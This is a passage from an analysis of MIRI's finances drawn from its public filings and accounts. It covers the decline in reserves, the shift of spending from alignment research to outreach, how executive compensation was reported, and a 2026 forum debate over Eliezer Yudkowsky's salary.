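| 2021 | $29.6m | $6.8m | 4.4 |
| 2022 | $23.8m | $5.3m | 4.5 |
| 2023 | $19.7m | $6.9m | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $15.2m | $6.5m | 2.3 |
| 2025 | $12.4m | $7.7m | 1.6 |

The figure rose slightly in 2022, despite heavy investment losses, because MIRI cut its spending. The 2021 estimate also proved accurate. If MIRI had received no income from 2022 to 2025, its actual spending would have left it with $3.2 million, enough for another five months.

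In its 2025 accounts, MIRI lists $11,953,059 in financial assets available within a year, enough for about 1.6 years of spending at the 2025 rate.

Investment returns slowed the decline. From 2023 to 2025 they came to $4.75 million, more than the $4.09 million that MIRI received in donations and grants. MIRI ran down its cash first, from $13.7 million at the end of 2022 to $2.2 million at the end of 2024. In 2025 it had to sell $5.7 million of investments, which left it with $9.3 million of investments at the end of the year. MIRI classifies all of these as equity securities in its accounts, so a 20% fall in their value would cost it the equivalent of about three months' spending.

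Much of the decline was consistent with MIRI's target of holding at least two years of reserves, since it had more than twice that at the end of 2021. According to *MIRI's 2024 end of year update*, it had expected to fall below the target during 2024, but lower spending than planned and a good year in the markets kept it just above.

MIRI's spending forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were too low. With a month of 2024 left, it projected $5.6 million for the year, but its accounts show $6.5 million. It projected $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025, raised this to about $7.1 million that December, and spent $7.66 million. MIRI may have prepared its forecasts on a different basis from its accounts. Depreciation is a common reason for such differences, but it was only $32,332 in 2024 and $142,947 in 2025, so it explains little of the gap.

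In the appeal for its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) gave a median budget of $8 million for 2026, which meant a reserve target of $16 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, so it set a goal of $6 million. It ended the year with $12.4 million. The fundraiser raised $3.40 million with matching, but donations and grants for all of 2025 came to $2.29 million, so at least $1.1 million of the fundraiser's total must belong to 2026 and is not in the year-end figure.

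MIRI later wrote that the fundraiser and the two large gifts of early 2026 had "roughly tripled" its reserves, which is a generous description. Adding the $12.9 million in gifts and the missing $1.1 million to the year-end balance gives about $26.4 million, before any spending in 2026. This is 2.6 times the $10 million that MIRI had expected to have without the fundraiser, and a little over twice what it had at the end of 2025. The total would cover more than three years of spending at the budgeted $8 million a year.

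### The release of restricted money in 2025

MIRI's unrestricted net assets rose by $3.18 million in 2025, while its total net assets fell by $2.87 million. The accounts show how this happened:

1. Start with the $8,990,523 in unrestricted net assets at the end of 2024.
2. Add $201,261 for the change in how MIRI values cryptocurrency.
3. Add $4,227,759 in unrestricted revenue.
4. Add $6,410,651 released from donor restrictions.
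5. Subtract $7,655,642 in expenses. The result is $12,174,552.

Without the release, MIRI would have ended the year with $5.76 million in unrestricted money. About 95% of the released money was the last part of the anonymous 2021 cryptocurrency gift. The other $325,354 had been restricted to particular research programmes.

Unrestricted net assets alone make MIRI's finances look worse in 2024 than they were, and make them appear to improve in 2025. At the end of 2024, MIRI's unrestricted money covered only 1.4 years of spending, but another $6.1 million in restricted money was about to become available. No similar amount will become available in 2026, because MIRI had only $195,310 in restricted money left.

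### From research to outreach

The audited accounts divide MIRI's spending as follows:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Research | $5,098,504 | $3,249,353 | $1,759,293 |
| Outreach | $948,460 | $1,758,514 | $3,804,017 |
| Management | $871,300 | $1,450,823 | $2,006,109 |
| Fundraising | $158,442 | $22,430 | $86,223 |

Research fell from 72% of spending to 23% in two years, while outreach rose from 13% to 50%. MIRI had announced the change in advance. In late 2020, it began to scale back its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. By 2023, when it published *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*, technical research was no longer its top priority.

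*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo Bourgon, 2024) explained the change. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger, so an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI seemed more achievable. Most commenters welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage technical research that might have helped.

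MIRI moved further away from alignment than the research line suggests, because it counts most of its AI governance work as research. The three publications it named in its 2024 return were all about governance, including one on how to verify international agreements. The accounts don't separate the two kinds of research, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining $1.76 million went to alignment.

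Lobbying was a small part of the new strategy. MIRI reported $232,701 in lobbying expenses for 2023 and $56,933 for 2024, far below the legal limits for a charity of its size.

MIRI's largest outreach project of 2025 was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. It argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list. From 2024 to 2025, MIRI's income from book sales and royalties rose from $6,272 to $377,593, and its advertising costs rose from $250 to $350,309.

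Advertising was only part of the book's cost, so those two figures don't show whether it roughly paid for itself. Outreach spending rose by $2.05 million that year, including increases of $888,000 in payments to contractors and $436,000 in salaries. MIRI stated that the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income". The size of the increase makes that easy to believe, but the accounts don't list the book's costs separately, so the difference can't be calculated from them.

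Some of this spending was probably temporary. MIRI's 2026 budget assigned $3.2 million to outreach, less than it spent in 2025, and $2.3 million to research, more than it spent in 2025. It planned to produce less new material and to help other people use its existing material.

Management costs also more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, partly because a larger office raised rent and depreciation. MIRI shared the space and received $243,975 in office-sharing fees in 2025, about half of what it spent on rent and occupancy.

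### Why "executive compensation" more than doubled in 2024

ProPublica gives MIRI's executive compensation as $1,312,328 for 2023 and $3,132,826 for 2024, a rise from 19% to 48% of spending. A reader could easily conclude that MIRI's leaders more than doubled their own pay while the organisation ran a large deficit.

In 2024, MIRI moved pay from "Other salaries and wages" to the line discussed above. "Other salaries and wages" fell from $2,810,326 to $1,173,478, but the two lines together rose only 4.5%, from $4,122,654 in 2023 to $4,306,304 in 2024. The audited accounts show the same totals for salaries.

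ProPublica's "executive compensation" is the line on Form 990 for current officers, directors, trustees and key employees. The 2023 figure matches, to within a dollar, the combined reportable compensation of five people: Yudkowsky, Soares, Bourgon, the deputy chief executive and one research fellow. The same five earned $1,513,779 in 2024, an increase of 15%. The other $1.62 million on the 2024 line went to other people, probably largely the six additional employees MIRI named in Part VII. The return doesn't explain the change.

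Total salaries then fell 10% in 2025, to $3.86 million, while payments to contractors nearly doubled to $1.46 million. The 2025 Form 990 will list pay for named individuals.

### Yudkowsky's pay, from grants to salary

According to *SIAI—An Examination*, SIAI paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research from 2002 to 2005, and noted in its returns that no public funds went towards them because he was also an officer. From 2006 it reported his pay as salary.

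Yudkowsky's reported pay for 2009 was about $95,000, which overstates his annual salary. He explained that the payroll company had paid his first month's salary for 2010 in the 2009 tax year. If the total covered thirteen equal months, his annual salary was about $88,000. The mistake would also have made his 2010 pay look a month too low, giving the false impression of a pay cut.

The table shows reportable compensation for selected years, based on ProPublica's data. It compares Yudkowsky with whoever was running MIRI at the time and with Edward Kmett, a programmer who was its highest-paid employee from 2018 to 2021.

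| Year | Yudkowsky | Head of MIRI | Kmett |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 2014 | $103,120 | $67,000 (Muehlhauser) | – |
| 2017 | $125,000 | $70,000 (Soares) | – |
| 2019 | $147,697 | $128,290 (Soares) | $428,513 |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 (Soares) | $599,902 |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 (Soares) | – |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $149,883 (Bourgon) | – |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $241,531 (Bourgon) | – |

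Yudkowsky's pay rose gradually until 2022, then tripled in 2023. That increase of $385,244 was more than 60% of the growth in MIRI's total salaries that year. His 2024 pay was 9% of MIRI's spending and slightly more than the contributions MIRI received that year, when it ran no fundraiser.

Yudkowsky's pay in 2024 was $68 more than Kmett's in 2021, when Kmett earned 3.6 times as much as Yudkowsky. The 2023 increase therefore brought Yudkowsky up to a level that MIRI had already paid a technical employee, although this doesn't explain why MIRI raised his pay.

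The people running MIRI have earned less than Yudkowsky in every year since 2014, the first for which ProPublica lists individual pay. The gap was widest in 2023, when Bourgon took over as chief executive and Yudkowsky earned 3.8 times as much. Eight people on that year's list earned more than Bourgon, including Soares, who had become president and earned $206,615. Bourgon's pay rose by 61% in 2024, while Soares's rose to $236,614. (Soares's total for 2024 is uncertain. MIRI put his other compensation at $10,635 in Part VII but at $30,635 in Schedule J, and one of the figures is probably a typing error.)

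### The rest of the staff

MIRI had 28 employees during 2024, and 15 people received more than $100,000. The seven listed employees who were not officers earned between $159,868 and $296,735, with a median of $199,959. Two of them also received unusually large amounts of other compensation, $132,111 and $222,834, which the figures above exclude.

It can also make someone look unpaid. MIRI's chief financial officer has a zero there for 2024 because he worked as an independent contractor outside the United States. The $117,221 MIRI paid for his services is in the column for other compensation.

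*Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* puts the most common reported pay for leaders and best-paid staff at AI safety and effective altruism organisations at about $178,000 in 2023. The median for the people MIRI listed that year, excluding Yudkowsky and the chief financial officer, was $185,272. MIRI's pay was therefore fairly typical of its field, with Yudkowsky's the clear exception.

### How the board set pay, and the criticism

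MIRI stated in Schedule O for 2024 that the board compared salaries with industry data and that members with a conflict of interest took no part. Yudkowsky chairs the board, so by this account he should have stayed out of the decision on his own salary.

The statement doesn't name the organisations the board used for comparison. The choice matters a great deal, because a salary of $600,000 looks very high next to those at most charities but much less so next to those at leading AI companies. The statement comes from the return for 2024, the year after the large increase. Schedule J lists Yudkowsky's $599,970 as a single amount, without dividing it between salary and bonus.

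People argued about Yudkowsky's pay on the EA Forum in early 2026, in the comments on a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The essay, by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, criticises the case that Yudkowsky and Soares make for AI risk. One commenter argued that MIRI depends financially on the belief that AI threatens humanity, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their jobs if they said the risk was low. Another said that anyone as worried as Yudkowsky should keep much less of the money and spend the rest on reducing the danger.

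A former MIRI intern replied that neither man's salary was high for the AI industry. The intern said that OpenAI researchers working on catastrophic risks started at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity, and that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, paid senior researchers up to $450,000. The intern added that someone with twenty years' experience might reasonably earn $600,000. Others answered that people with comparable skills earn far less outside Silicon Valley.

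The comparison with industry is a fair defence of the amount, but it doesn't explain the timing, since AI salaries were already high when MIRI was paying Yudkowsky $188,233. The argument about incentives can't explain where his views came from, because he was warning about AI long before he earned this much, but the salary could make those views harder to abandon. He pointed out that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s, and kept his job both times.

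One commenter attributed the salary to a donor who had wanted to make Yudkowsky rich enough to say that AI risk was not a serious problem, if he ever came to think so. Yudkowsky replied that there had been such a gift, but that it was a single gift of cryptocurrency and did not pass through MIRI. The commenter then withdrew the explanation. Yudkowsky wrote that, as he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him savings after years of low pay, so that he would feel freer to speak or change his mind. He did not explain the 2023 increase in his reply, and MIRI's end-of-year posts for 2024 and 2025 don't mention it.
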